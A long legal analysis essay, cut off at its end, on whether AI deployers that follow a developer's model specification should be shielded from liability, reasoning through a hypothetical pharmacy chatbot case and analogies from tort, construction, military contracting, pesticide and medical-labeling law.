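# Should Following a Developer's Model Specification Shield AI Deployers from Liability?

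## What would such a safe harbor shield, and from what?

A safe harbor is a legal rule that protects a party from liability if the party meets stated conditions. In artificial intelligence, it could protect the deployer, meaning the business or public body that uses an AI system with customers, patients, staff or the public. In rough outline, the developer, the company that trains or supplies the system, would publish documents on how the system should behave and how to run it. A deployer that followed those documents would be protected if the system still injured someone.

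In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain puts an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions. The chain licenses a general-purpose model and adds its own instructions and drug leaflets. The developer's guide tells health businesses to connect the model to approved drug information, tell customers they are talking to a machine, offer a route to a human pharmacist and keep logs. The chain does all of this. A customer asks how much of a painkiller she can take alongside a cold remedy that contains the same drug. The leaflets give the correct limit, but the assistant gives a daily total well above it. She follows the answer, which no employee of the chain has seen, and ends up in hospital with liver damage.

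### The parties and the documents

Here the injured person is also the user. If she had asked on behalf of her father, he would be an injured third party who had never used the system. The developer and deployer can be the same company or separate ones, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Two separate companies can agree by contract how to share a loss, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, but the customer is not a party to that contract.

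The AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be at fault or pay anyone. Even so, when Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American mock jurors to divide the fault for accidents involving generative AI, 36 percent gave the system a share. Once the researchers ruled the system out, the blame often moved to the victim or the user (in 27 to 73 percent of those cases, depending on how one counts). California's AB 316 bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI acted on its own, as the law firm Baker Botts explains.

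Developers write several kinds of document, for different readers:

| Document | What the developer puts in it | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|
| Model specification | How it wants the model to behave, and whose instructions win when they conflict | Its own staff, businesses, users, researchers, policymakers |
| Model card or system card | Training, tests, intended uses, limits and known risks | The public, especially technical readers |
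| Usage policies | What people may and may not do with the model | Everyone who uses it, deployers included |
| Instructions for use | Permitted uses, settings, human oversight, monitoring | The deployer |
| Technical guides | How to connect and configure the model | The deployer's engineers |

The best-known model specification is the Model Spec from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec covers the model, not the entire product, and that separate usage policies set out how people should use it. (OpenAI calls the businesses that build on its models "developers", but most of them are deployers in the sense used here.) A statute that simply required the pharmacy to comply with the model specification would therefore point it to a document containing few instructions for a pharmacy.

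Legislators can also define "model specification" more broadly. The *RISE Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, includes the hidden instructions that a model receives before a user types anything and the guidance that a developer gives to the people who rate the model's answers during training. A pharmacy that deploys the model could hardly "follow" the rating guidance, because it doesn't rate those answers.

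### Three meanings of compliance

Suppose the chain tells the court that it complied with the specification. It might mean that it connected the leaflets, offered the human pharmacist and kept the logs, as the documents told it to. Strictly speaking, the chain would then have complied with the instructions for use.

Following the specification might instead mean that the chain kept its configuration within what the specification permits. OpenAI separates hard rules, which no business or user can override, from defaults, which they can. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. So the chain may give its assistant a brisk tone or confine it to health questions. But this standard is easy to meet. A chain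 that told its assistant to answer in one line and leave out caveats would probably still meet it, even though those instructions would have made a wrong dose more dangerous.

Or the chain might mean that the model behaved as specified. The chain can't promise that, and at present neither can the developer. When OpenAI tested how consistently its models follow the Spec, it found 72 percent compliance for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The tests were designed to cover as many of the Spec's provisions as possible with a few examples each, so the results don't show how often the models err on everyday questions. But OpenAI gives reasons to expect some gap to persist: training can lag behind a revised Spec, can accidentally teach the wrong behavior, and can never cover every situation. When OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026, it again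 said that its current models did not fully reflect it, according to a Reuters story carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

The chain controls its settings, staff and procedures, but not how the model responds to a particular question. It can learn that only by testing questions or reading what others have published. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, divides the evidence into how models behave and what processes developers follow, and finds significant gaps in the evidence available.

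In the pharmacy case, a model that confidently states a wrong dose departs from any specification that calls for truthful answers. If the law protected the chain only when the model behaved well, the chain would lose protection in exactly the kind of accident it wanted protection from. A usable safe harbor therefore has to depend on the deployer's own conduct, meaning the instructions it followed and the configuration it chose.

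### What the customer could sue for

Negligence is the default claim. The customer must show that the chain owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty by falling short of what a reasonable person would have done, that the breach caused her injury, that the connection was close enough for the law to count, and that she suffered damage. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) describes a test for breach named after the judge Learned Hand. Under this test, a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the harm it could expect to prevent, or B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose a pharmacist's review of every answer about doses would cost the chain $60,000 a year and remove a 3 percent yearly chance of a $4 million injury. The expected loss is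 $120,000 a year, so skipping the review is negligent by this test, even if the developer's guide never mentions a review. A safe harbor would shield the chain from liability in that case, as long as it had followed the guide.

Negligence can be hard to prove when nobody can explain why a model answered as it did. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts borrow a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. If a model clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, the claim could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

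Strict product liability makes the maker or seller of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, no matter how careful they were. For AI, this liability is less strict in practice. Herbosch notes that lawyers usually class a harmful output as a design defect, and courts commonly judge designs by weighing risk against utility, a test close to negligence. The law is also unsettled on when software counts as a product.

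Failure to warn is a claim that a product was defective because its instructions or warnings were inadequate. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would require the claimant to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it, and that reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced it. The developer's documentation would therefore serve, in the same lawsuit, as the supply chain's proof of compliance and as the customer's evidence against the developer.

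Warranty claims allege a broken promise. Under the AI LEAD Act, any material positive statement or description of the product could be an express warranty, so a line in a system card that recommends the model for medication questions might qualify. OpenAI's Spec would make a poor warranty because OpenAI presents it partly as a target and expressly declines to claim that its models already meet it.

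Statutory liability arises when a legislature creates a duty of its own. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides liability for unlawful discrimination between developer and deployer by relative fault, and the developer is liable only if the deployer used the system for its intended purpose. The law does not apply to a wrong dose, but it shows why a safe harbor has to name the claims it covers, because protection from negligence suits would not automatically extend to a duty that another statute imposes.

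The developer is the first target for claims of defective design, missing warnings and broken promises about the model. The natural claim against the pharmacy chain is negligence, so a deployer's safe harbor would mainly shield it from negligence claims. It would also cover product claims where a court treats the deployer as a seller.

### How much protection

A legislature could attach very different consequences to the same act of compliance. From weakest to strongest for the deployer:

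1. Compliance is evidence of care. The chain tells the jury that it followed the guide, and the jury gives that whatever weight it likes. The AI LEAD Act would treat a developer's compliance with safety regulations this way: a court may consider it, but it does not rule out a finding that the product was defective.

2. Compliance raises a rebuttable presumption. The court must conclude that the chain took reasonable care unless the customer proves otherwise. She might do it with emails in which staff discuss earlier wrong doses.

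3. Compliance is an affirmative defense. The chain has to raise it and prove it. If it succeeds, it defeats the claims the statute covers even though the customer has proved everything else. Her emails no longer help her, unless the statute makes an exception for dangers the deployer knew about.

4. Compliance gets the deployer dismissed in favor of the developer. The chain leaves the case early and the customer carries on against the company that made the model. Under the AI LEAD Act a court would have to dismiss a deployer on request if the developer was in the case, within the court's reach and able to pay, and if the deployer had neither substantially modified the system nor intentionally misused it. A use that the developer intended would count as neither, so a developer's statement of intended use would carry real legal weight.

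5. Compliance brings full immunity. The customer has no claim against the chain for the accident, whether or not anybody else can pay. The RISE Act comes close to this, but for developers. A developer that published its model card and model specification, kept them current and told professionals about known limits would be immune when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional used its product for a client and the product erred. Recklessness and willful misconduct would fall outside the immunity.

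The rules are ranked here by how much they help the deployer, and the customer might rank them differently. If the deployer is dismissed on the AI LEAD Act's terms, the customer still has a defendant who can pay, although she has to prove her case against it. An affirmative defense ranks lower because it helps the deployer less, but it doesn't guarantee the customer such a defendant.

### The short case on each side

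The argument for a shield starts from predictability. A chain that cannot tell what a court will expect of it may never switch the assistant on, even if the assistant would have done customers more good than harm. One industry association made this point about insurance in comments collected in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), a report from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. It wrote that AI had been able to assess photographs of car crashes for years, but that companies had been afraid to use it because of liability. Senator Lummis's office made a similar argument for developers, who face different liability standards from state to state, in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*.

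Small firms have a further complaint, since a pharmacy with two branches cannot inspect training data or run thousands of test conversations. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, includes a finding that deployers have limited ability to test a model or guard against its faults, while developers use contracts to shift liability to them. If so, it seems fair to ask a small pharmacy only to read the guide and follow it. The Institute's bill would void contracts that make a deployer cover the developer's liability, but it would still hold deployers liable alongside developers where their own acts helped cause the harm. Congress has not settled who should pay either. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports a draft that would make developers easier to sue, and Roll Call's *Senators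 debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his own party.

One objection to the shield is that the developer, which writes the guide, is also the pharmacy's supplier and wants its business. If following the guide protects the pharmacy from lawsuits, a guide that is easy to follow becomes a selling point, and the developer gets to decide how much care its own customers owe to strangers. The woman in hospital never saw the guide and had no say in it. The pharmacy may also be a better judge of the danger than the developer. Herbosch generally favors holding developers responsible but argues that a user's accountability should grow with its capacity to make an informed decision, and a pharmacy chain employs people who know the safe limit for a painkiller.

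## How does tort law treat someone who followed another party's specification?

Unless a legislature creates a safe harbor, the pharmacy chain's compliance with the developer's guide is little more than evidence. American courts usually treat compliance with trade custom or a rulebook the same way. A few doctrines excuse the follower outright, and the reasons for those exceptions would be useful to anyone drafting an AI safe harbor.

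### Custom, standards and statutes

Following industry custom does not always protect a defendant from liability. In the leading case, *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held a tug owner liable after two coal barges sank in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Neither of the tugs towing the barges, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, had a working radio receiver, which would have brought news of the weather in time for both to shelter at the Delaware Breakwater. Only one tug line supplied radios at the time. The others relied on sets that belonged to the crew, and the crew's sets on these two tugs were out of order. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole trade can be slow to adopt a useful device, and that some precautions are so important that a defendant is not excused for omitting them even if everyone else does too. The tug owner did not bear the whole loss, because the barges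 had leaked and their pumps had failed.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a summary of case law that judges often follow, contains the general rule that compliance with custom is evidence that a defendant took care but does not rule out a finding of negligence. (Medicine is the main exception, since courts usually let professional custom set a doctor's standard of care.) Custom includes standards that private organizations publish. One developer's guide to its own product is weaker evidence, because it records what a single supplier recommends. It could become a custom if most pharmacies configured their assistants by it, but a court could still decide, as Hand did, that the whole trade was taking too little care.

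Statutes have a less even effect, because violating one hurts a defendant more than complying with one helps. Someone who violates a safety statute without an excuse is negligent as a matter of law (negligence per se) if the legislature designed the statute to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect a class of people that includes the victim. Excuses include a reasonable attempt to comply and justified ignorance of the facts that made the statute apply. *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability* explains that courts treat legislative and regulatory standards as minimums, so meeting them is only some evidence of care. Under the Restatement, however, a court can't find someone negligent for omitting a precaution that a statute forbade.

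A separate Restatement on products liability applies much the same approach to defective products, but its commentary allows for unusual cases in which compliance should settle the matter. In those cases, the safety standard should be recent and address the specific design or warning in dispute, and the court should be confident that the people who set it were thorough, fair and expert. Texas has a weaker version in statute, under which a manufacturer whose product met a mandatory federal safety standard is presumed not liable. The claimant can rebut this presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate, or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the federal government or misrepresented it.

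A full safe harbor for AI deployers would give compliance with a developer's own specification more force than courts ordinarily give compliance with a statute.

### A builder, a dry dock and a helicopter

Three doctrines do excuse the follower:

| Doctrine | Who wrote the specification | What the follower had to disclose | Who was left to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract-specification defense | The customer or its architect | Any danger obvious to a competent builder | The customer or architect, if at fault |
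| *United States v. Spearin* | The government, as owner | Nothing, since he knew of no flaw | The government, which owed the builder for his losses |
| Government contractor defense | The government, or the supplier with the government's approval | Dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not | Nobody in tort, if the victim was a service member |

Under the contract-specification defense, a builder who follows the plans is not negligent if the design turns out to be unsafe, unless the design was so plainly bad that a competent builder would have seen the danger. New York's highest court stated the rule in *Ryan v. Feeney & Sheehan Building Co.* (1924). The rule exists because the customer relies on the builder only for construction, and on someone else or its own judgment for the design. The defense applies to negligence claims, but courts disagree on whether it also applies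 to strict product liability claims. In *Michalko v. Cooke Color & Chemical Corp.* (1982), New Jersey's Supreme Court allowed a strict liability claim against a company that had rebuilt part of a press to the owner's specifications without a safety device.

*United States v. Spearin* (1918) concerned a builder's own losses. Spearin had agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard to the government's plans, which required him first to reroute a sewer that crossed the site. He rebuilt the sewer as the plans specified. About a year later, during heavy rain and a high tide, a dam in a connecting sewer forced water back into the rebuilt one, which burst and flooded the excavation. The plans had not shown the dam. Spearin refused to continue until the government accepted responsibility, and the government cancelled the contract. The Supreme Court upheld a judgment for him of about $141,000.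 It held that a contractor who must build to the owner's plans is not liable for defects in them, and that general clauses requiring Spearin to inspect the site and check the plans did not make him liable.

*Spearin* offers a deployer limited help. The case decided which of two contracting parties bore a loss, and no outsider had been injured. Its reasoning would at most give the pharmacy chain a claim against the developer for a faulty guide, and would not give it a defense against the woman in hospital. The developer could also disclaim any promise that the guide is sound in its terms of service, and the Future of Life Institute's complaint that developers use contracts to shift liability suggests that many would.

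The government contractor defense protects the follower most. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia in 1983 but drowned inside the aircraft. His father blamed the design of the escape hatch, which opened outward, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded $725,000 against the manufacturer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that federal law bars a claim of defective design in military equipment if:

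1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the supplier warned the United States about dangers in the use of the equipment that the supplier knew of and the United States did not.

The Court sent the case back to the court of appeals to apply that test. It explained that without the third condition, a supplier could escape liability just by building to the approved plans. The supplier would then have a motive to keep quiet about a danger, because it might lose the contract by speaking up.

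Justice Scalia's opinion also gives an example of a purchase the defense does not cover. If a procurement officer orders stock helicopters by model number, and they happen to have hatches that open outward, the government has made no decision about hatches for the courts to protect. The maker therefore remains liable for its own design.

When a manufacturer wins with this defense, the victim's family is left with only military benefits, because the federal government, which wrote the specification, is immune from suits by service members over injuries in service. The Court was protecting the government's freedom to weigh safety against military performance, and it is difficult to think of an equivalent reason to protect a pharmacy's choice of chatbot.

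### Ohio's security law and the pesticide label

Legislatures can also attach liability protection to a published standard. Ohio did this for data security in 2018. A business has an affirmative defense to tort claims, but not contract claims, that blame a data breach on poor security if it created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework. The frameworks listed in the statute include the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the federal standards institute, and the ISO 27000 series of international standards. Hospitals and banks can rely on the federal security rules that already bind them. How much a business has to do depends on its size, the sensitivity of its data, its resources and the cost of the tools. When a framework changes, the business has a year to conform to the new version.

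There is little evidence of the law's effect. No published study seems to have compared breaches or security spending in Ohio with those in other states. Most data-breach suits settle or end on other grounds before a court has to decide whether a security program met a standard. Other states copied the idea without waiting for results. Utah passed a similar law in 2021, and Connecticut passed a narrower one that blocks only punitive damages.

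Ohio's approach is attractive for AI because NIST does not sell the software that the business is trying to secure, so it would not lose customers by requiring too much. But when the defense succeeds, the people whose data leaked have nobody to compensate them, since they can't sue the standards body and can rarely find the thief.

Pesticide labels are more binding than any framework because users must obey them by law. As the law professor Michael Herz explains in The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to approve a label before the product goes on sale, and anyone who then uses the product in a manner inconsistent with the label violates the federal pesticide statute, FIFRA. But obeying the label doesn't bring immunity. In *Langan v. Valicopters* (1977), for example, Washington's Supreme Court held a crop-spraying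 company strictly liable to organic farmers after its spray drifted onto their land, so perfect obedience to the label would not have been a defense.

The Supreme Court's major pesticide cases have concerned the manufacturer that wrote the label. In 2000, Texas peanut farmers used Strongarm, a new weedkiller that Dow recommended on its label for all areas where peanuts grow. It damaged their crops in alkaline soil. The EPA had approved the label without evaluating how well the product worked, and before the next season Dow added a warning against use on such soils. These farmers resemble AI deployers more closely than Spearin does, because they bought a product, relied on what the seller wrote about where to use it, and were harmed.

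FIFRA forbids states to impose labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Court held that the statute did not bar the farmers' claims for defective design, negligent testing and breach of an express warranty. It sent the failure-to-warn claim back to the lower courts, where the claim could proceed if they found that the state's duty to warn matched the federal one.

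The Court made that route much narrower in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, decided on June 25, 2026. John Durnell developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma after using the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had not put a cancer warning on the label. The EPA has consistently found that glyphosate, then Roundup's active ingredient, is not likely to cause cancer, though the World Health Organization's cancer agency classifies it as a probable carcinogen. The Court held, seven to two, that FIFRA preempts Durnell's claim, meaning that federal law displaces it.

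The majority based its decision on how little choice Monsanto had. Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that the company had to use the approved label and could not change it without the EPA's permission, so a state duty to add a cancer warning was a different requirement. Justice Jackson's dissent, which Justice Gorsuch joined, relied on *Bates*. She argued that if the EPA's approval settled the matter, the Court would have had no reason in 2005 to send the farmers' claims back for comparison.

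Commentators disagree about how far the ruling extends. Hjelmaas expects companies under similar federal approval schemes to invoke it. Herz, in The Regulatory Review, thinks it concerns one provision of one statute, and points out that plaintiffs can still bring claims on theories other than failure to warn. Either way, the ruling offers little to AI companies at present, because Monsanto won on the ground that it could not freely change its label. No federal agency approves the system card of a general-purpose model, and the developer can rewrite its own guide whenever it likes.

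### What courts have decided about AI so far

Neither of the two best-known AI cases has tested the defense that the deployer followed the vendor's guide. The first was a dispute over a few hundred dollars. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, as his grandmother had just died. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already traveled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel.

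Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it could not be liable for what the chatbot had told the customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. This reasoning counts against the pharmacy chain, whose leaflets also gave the right answer while its assistant gave the wrong one.

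But Air Canada gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision in *Moffatt* contains nothing about a vendor's instructions or whether the airline had followed any. The tribunal found a lack of reasonable care with almost no evidence about the care the airline had taken. A deployer with a full record of testing and compliance would at least have had evidence to offer in its defense. *Moffatt* leaves open how much weight that evidence would have carried, and the decision does not bind other courts in any case.

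*Mobley v. Workday* is a much larger case, and it concerns discrimination statutes rather than negligence. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that screen candidates through Workday's software and got none. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour. He sued Workday, the vendor, and the employers that deployed the software are not defendants.

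In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2024), Judge Rita Lin let the main federal claims go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She contrasted Workday's software, which allegedly takes part in deciding whom to reject, with a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by birth date and filter out everyone over 40. In the spreadsheet example, the employer makes the decision without any involvement from the spreadsheet's maker. She also wrote that employers cannot escape liability for discrimination by delegating hiring to a third party. No employer was in court to contest that point, but it suggests that a deployer would struggle to shift its responsibility to a vendor by relying on the vendor's documents.

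The judge's most useful example for a safe harbor is a vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically black college, which employers then use without knowing what it does. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. The judge reasoned that if the vendor were exempt too, apparently nobody would be liable. She was willing to excuse the unknowing employer only if the victim could hold the vendor liable.

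In 2025 the court in *Mobley v. Workday* granted preliminary certification of a nationwide collective action on the age claim, HR Dive reports. In June 2026 it allowed claims under California law to proceed and rejected Workday's argument that it could not be liable where its customers were not, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. On July 6, 2026, the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants can sue over practices that disproportionately harm older people, even if the harm is unintended, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports. None of these rulings decided whether Workday discriminated.

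In May 2026, a magistrate judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The ruling may matter to deployers because a vendor could tell them how to use its product fairly while withholding the relevant tests from people who sue.

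### When the author is the seller

As a rough pattern, following a specification excuses the follower most when the specification's author is independent of the seller or remains answerable for mistakes, and when the follower had no reason to see the danger. But Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, reports that many scholars consider the rules on statutory violation, compliance and preemption a muddle without a coherent theory.

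The pharmacy chain is a buyer following the seller's specification, whereas in the builder and helicopter cases a seller followed the buyer's. A buyer has good reason to get a specification right, because it will use the dry dock or its crews will fly in the helicopter. A developer has less reason, because a demanding specification may reduce its sales and the people who get hurt are another company's customers. Much like Scalia's procurement officer, the chain also ordered a stock model, and it made no decision about how that model handles questions about painkillers.

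The guide would also do badly on the products Restatement's conditions for treating compliance as conclusive. It may well be recent, but it probably won't address the specific danger in dispute, such as taking the painkiller with a cold remedy that contains the same drug. And a court would have little reason to trust the process behind the guide if the seller had been the only participant.

A specification written by the seller can still support a defense. Monsanto wrote the Roundup label, and the EPA's approval gave it legal force. Approval by an independent body could do the same for a developer's specification. Ramakrishnan argues for giving government institutions or credibly neutral experts the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce risks, partly because fear of tort suits discourages developers from looking for and disclosing risks. *Boyle* addressed a similar incentive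 to conceal risks, but there the contractor following the specification had that incentive. With AI, the developer who wrote the specification usually knows more about the model's weaknesses than the deployer does. A safe harbor that copied *Boyle*'s third condition would put the duty to warn on the pharmacy chain, which may have records of customer complaints but has never seen the developer's internal tests.

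The other way to fit the pattern is to keep the developer liable. If the injured customer can sue the developer over a bad guide and collect, protecting the chain looks much like protecting a builder whose client chose the design. If the developer is also immune, the customer can't recover from anyone, as happened to the Boyle family, but here no military decision justifies that result.

The follower's own knowledge also matters. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI largely resembles traditional products and that tort law needs targeted refinements, which suggests that the builder's rule could carry over. The rule would treat deployers who followed a specification differently depending on what they knew. A furniture shop whose assistant fails in a way that no shopkeeper could have predicted is like a builder whose plans looked sound. A pharmacy chain that lets an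 assistant state painkiller doses without a pharmacist reading the answers has a much harder case, because every pharmacist knows what too much of the drug does to the liver and that customers take it with cold remedies. Under the builder's rule, the chain could lose even if it had followed every line of the guide.

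## What has happened when hospitals and doctors followed the label?

American doctors and hospitals have used manufacturers' written directions for decades, and courts have often had to decide how much those directions count when a patient is harmed. Following them has usually helped the defense as evidence, but it has not made doctors and hospitals immune from liability, even though a federal regulator oversees the directions.

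### Who has to warn whom

Anyone who sells a prescription drug or medical device in the United States must supply labeling with enough information for a practitioner to use it safely. A drug's labeling is its package insert, and a device's is its instructions for use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the insert for a new drug and reviews the labeling of devices that need its permission to go on sale.

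The FDA leaves the practice of medicine to doctors and the states, so a doctor may prescribe an approved drug for a condition that its label does not cover. Lawyers call this off-label use. In a survey of the case law, a lawyer who defends drug and device companies and writes under the pen name Bexis notes that the Supreme Court described the practice as generally accepted in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001).

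Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients about a product's dangers by warning the doctor. The usual reasons, which the Washington Supreme Court repeated in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), are that the doctor knows both the product and the patient, and that the patient relies mainly on the doctor's judgment. The doctrine protects the manufacturer. The doctor must then warn the patient and exercise independent judgment, so following the label is not by itself a complete defense for the doctor.

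Some courts have used the doctrine to protect pharmacists too. In Alabama, a pharmacist generally has no duty to warn customers about a drug's hazardous side effects, according to a 50-state survey by the law firm Reed Smith. That rule is a poor fit for the pharmacy chain with the faulty assistant. No doctor acted as an intermediary when the customer asked about her painkiller, and the assistant told her the wrong dose rather than merely failing to warn her.

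### The package insert in court

Among the cases, the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Mulder v. Parke Davis & Company* (1970) gives a manufacturer's directions the most weight. In 1965 Dr. Frank Mork prescribed the antibiotic chloromycetin for Helen Mulder's ear infection. Parke Davis had warned in the insert that the drug could cause fatal blood disorders, that doctors should keep it for serious infections, and that blood studies during treatment were essential. Mork knew the recommended dose but chose a different one, and he did not take the white blood cell counts that an expert witness said were proper practice. Mulder died in January 1966 after her bone marrow failed.

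The court cleared Parke Davis, because Mork already knew what was in the warning, and ordered a new trial for the doctor. When the state medical association asked for clarification, the court set out a rule. If a manufacturer has told doctors when and for which disorders to prescribe a drug, what precautions to take, and what the dangers are, a doctor's departure from those recommendations is prima facie evidence of negligence. A jury can find against the doctor on that evidence unless he justifies the departure. The plaintiff still needs medical testimony that the departure caused the injury.

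The court reasoned in part that a manufacturer has a far better opportunity than an ordinary practitioner to learn how its product should be used, and that reasoning would apply to AI as well. But the rule also depends on directions precise enough for a jury to recognize a departure. In *Lhotka v. Larson*, a later Minnesota case about a baby born prematurely, a dissenting judge reported that the majority had refused to apply *Mulder* partly because the manufacturers' recommendations were not clear and explicit enough. An AI developer's instruction to "use appropriate human oversight" would probably be too vague for the same reason.

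Most courts give the insert less weight. Roberta Spensieri was 29 when a stroke left her quadriplegic and unable to speak, within a month of her starting an estrogen drug that her doctor had prescribed by telephone. At trial she offered pages from the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, an annual collection of entries written by drug manufacturers, to prove how a careful doctor would have acted. The judge excluded them, and the jury found for the doctors.

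In *Spensieri v. Lasky* (1999), the New York Court of Appeals upheld that result and rejected the *Mulder* rule. The court reasoned that manufacturers write these entries to satisfy the FDA, to advertise, to inform doctors and to limit their own liability. It also reasoned that a jury needs an expert to relate the entries to a particular patient, and that if the entries were enough on their own, drug companies would set the medical profession's standard of care.

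Bexis counts New York's view as the modern majority rule, under which courts usually admit the insert but want expert testimony alongside it. The decisions that accepted the insert without expert testimony are mostly older. In one from 1974, South Dakota's Supreme Court thought that a busy doctor had no choice but to prescribe as the manufacturer recommended. Bexis is not neutral in these disputes, since the defense bar's clients sell drugs for which off-label prescriptions matter, but Bexis lists many cases from many states.

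These patients were trying to use the manufacturer's label against a doctor, whereas a deployer seeking a safe harbor would use the developer's specification in its own defense. New York's reasoning is still a problem for the deployer. If a manufacturer cannot set the standard for finding a doctor negligent, it is hard to see why it could set the standard for clearing one. A New York doctor's usual protection is having followed professional custom. A doctor who prescribed the labeled dose and then ignored a patient's alarming symptoms would get little help from the label.

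*Mulder* isn't a precedent for immunity either. Under its rule, departing from the label counts against a doctor, but following it doesn't guarantee protection. A legislature could copy this rule for AI. A deployer who ignored a clear instruction would have to explain why, while one who followed every instruction would still have to show reasonable care if the injured person produced evidence against it.

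### Thirty-nine infections in Seattle

A duodenoscope is a flexible tube with a camera at its tip. Doctors pass it down a patient's throat to treat problems such as blocked bile ducts. Hospitals reuse the scopes, so staff have to clean and disinfect them between patients, following the manufacturer's instructions. In 2010 Olympus, which controlled about 85 percent of the American market for such scopes, launched the TJF-Q180V. Olympus had sealed off a crucial section of the new scope to keep bacteria out, and advertised it as easier to clean.

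Olympus had reason to doubt this before the launch. KFF Health News' *Judge Orders New Olympus Trial Over Superbug Death* reports that in 2008 a nurse at a Norwegian hospital trying out a prototype raised concerns about cleaning inside the tip. Olympus employees discussed adding a special brush, but one executive objected that promoting a brush would make it harder to sell the scope on its cleanliness. He also worried that it might delay the product. Olympus launched the scope without the brush.

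In January 2011, Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle complained to Olympus about debris inside the scope's tip that was extremely difficult to remove. The next year, about 22 patients at a Dutch hospital caught infections linked to the scope. An independent expert from Delft University of Technology examined it and found cracks and crevices that could harbor bacteria and were very hard to clean. The expert recommended updating the cleaning instructions, according to the Justice Department's *Olympus Medical Systems Corporation, Former Senior Executive Plead Guilty to Distributing Endoscopes*.

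Susumu Nishina, an Olympus executive in Tokyo, dismissed much of the expert's report. He wrote that the company had confirmed that following the manual cleaned the scope sufficiently. Olympus alerted European hospitals in January 2013, but in February Nishina told the company's American managers not to send a broad warning to American hospitals. Olympus first alerted those hospitals in February 2015, after the Los Angeles Times reported infections at a Los Angeles hospital, according to the newspaper's *Superbug outbreaks*.

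By then the outbreak at Virginia Mason had infected 39 patients, and 18 of them had died. The hospital said that those who died had underlying illnesses. One of them, Richard Bigler, was 57 and had pancreatic cancer when he died in August 2013. His widow, Theresa Bigler, learned of the outbreak from a newspaper and sued both the hospital and Olympus. Virginia Mason then joined her case against Olympus while remaining a defendant in it.

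The hospital said that it had meticulously followed Olympus's cleaning instructions. Olympus denied this and blamed the hospital for the infection. KFF Health News reports in *Widow Unleashes Court Fight Against Scope Maker Olympus Over Superbug Outbreak* that federal, state and county officials had investigated and concluded that the hospital followed proper cleaning procedures. An AI deployer should expect a similar dispute, because a developer that is sued has a strong motive to argue that its customer did not follow the specification, and it can claim to know better than anyone what the specification required.

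After a trial of about eight weeks in 2017, the jury returned a mixed verdict. The breakdown below combines KFF Health News' *Scope Maker Olympus Hit With $6.6 Million Verdict In Superbug Outbreak Case* with the Expert Institute's more detailed *Medical Device Company Ordered to Pay $6.6 Million in “Superbug” Infection Case*.

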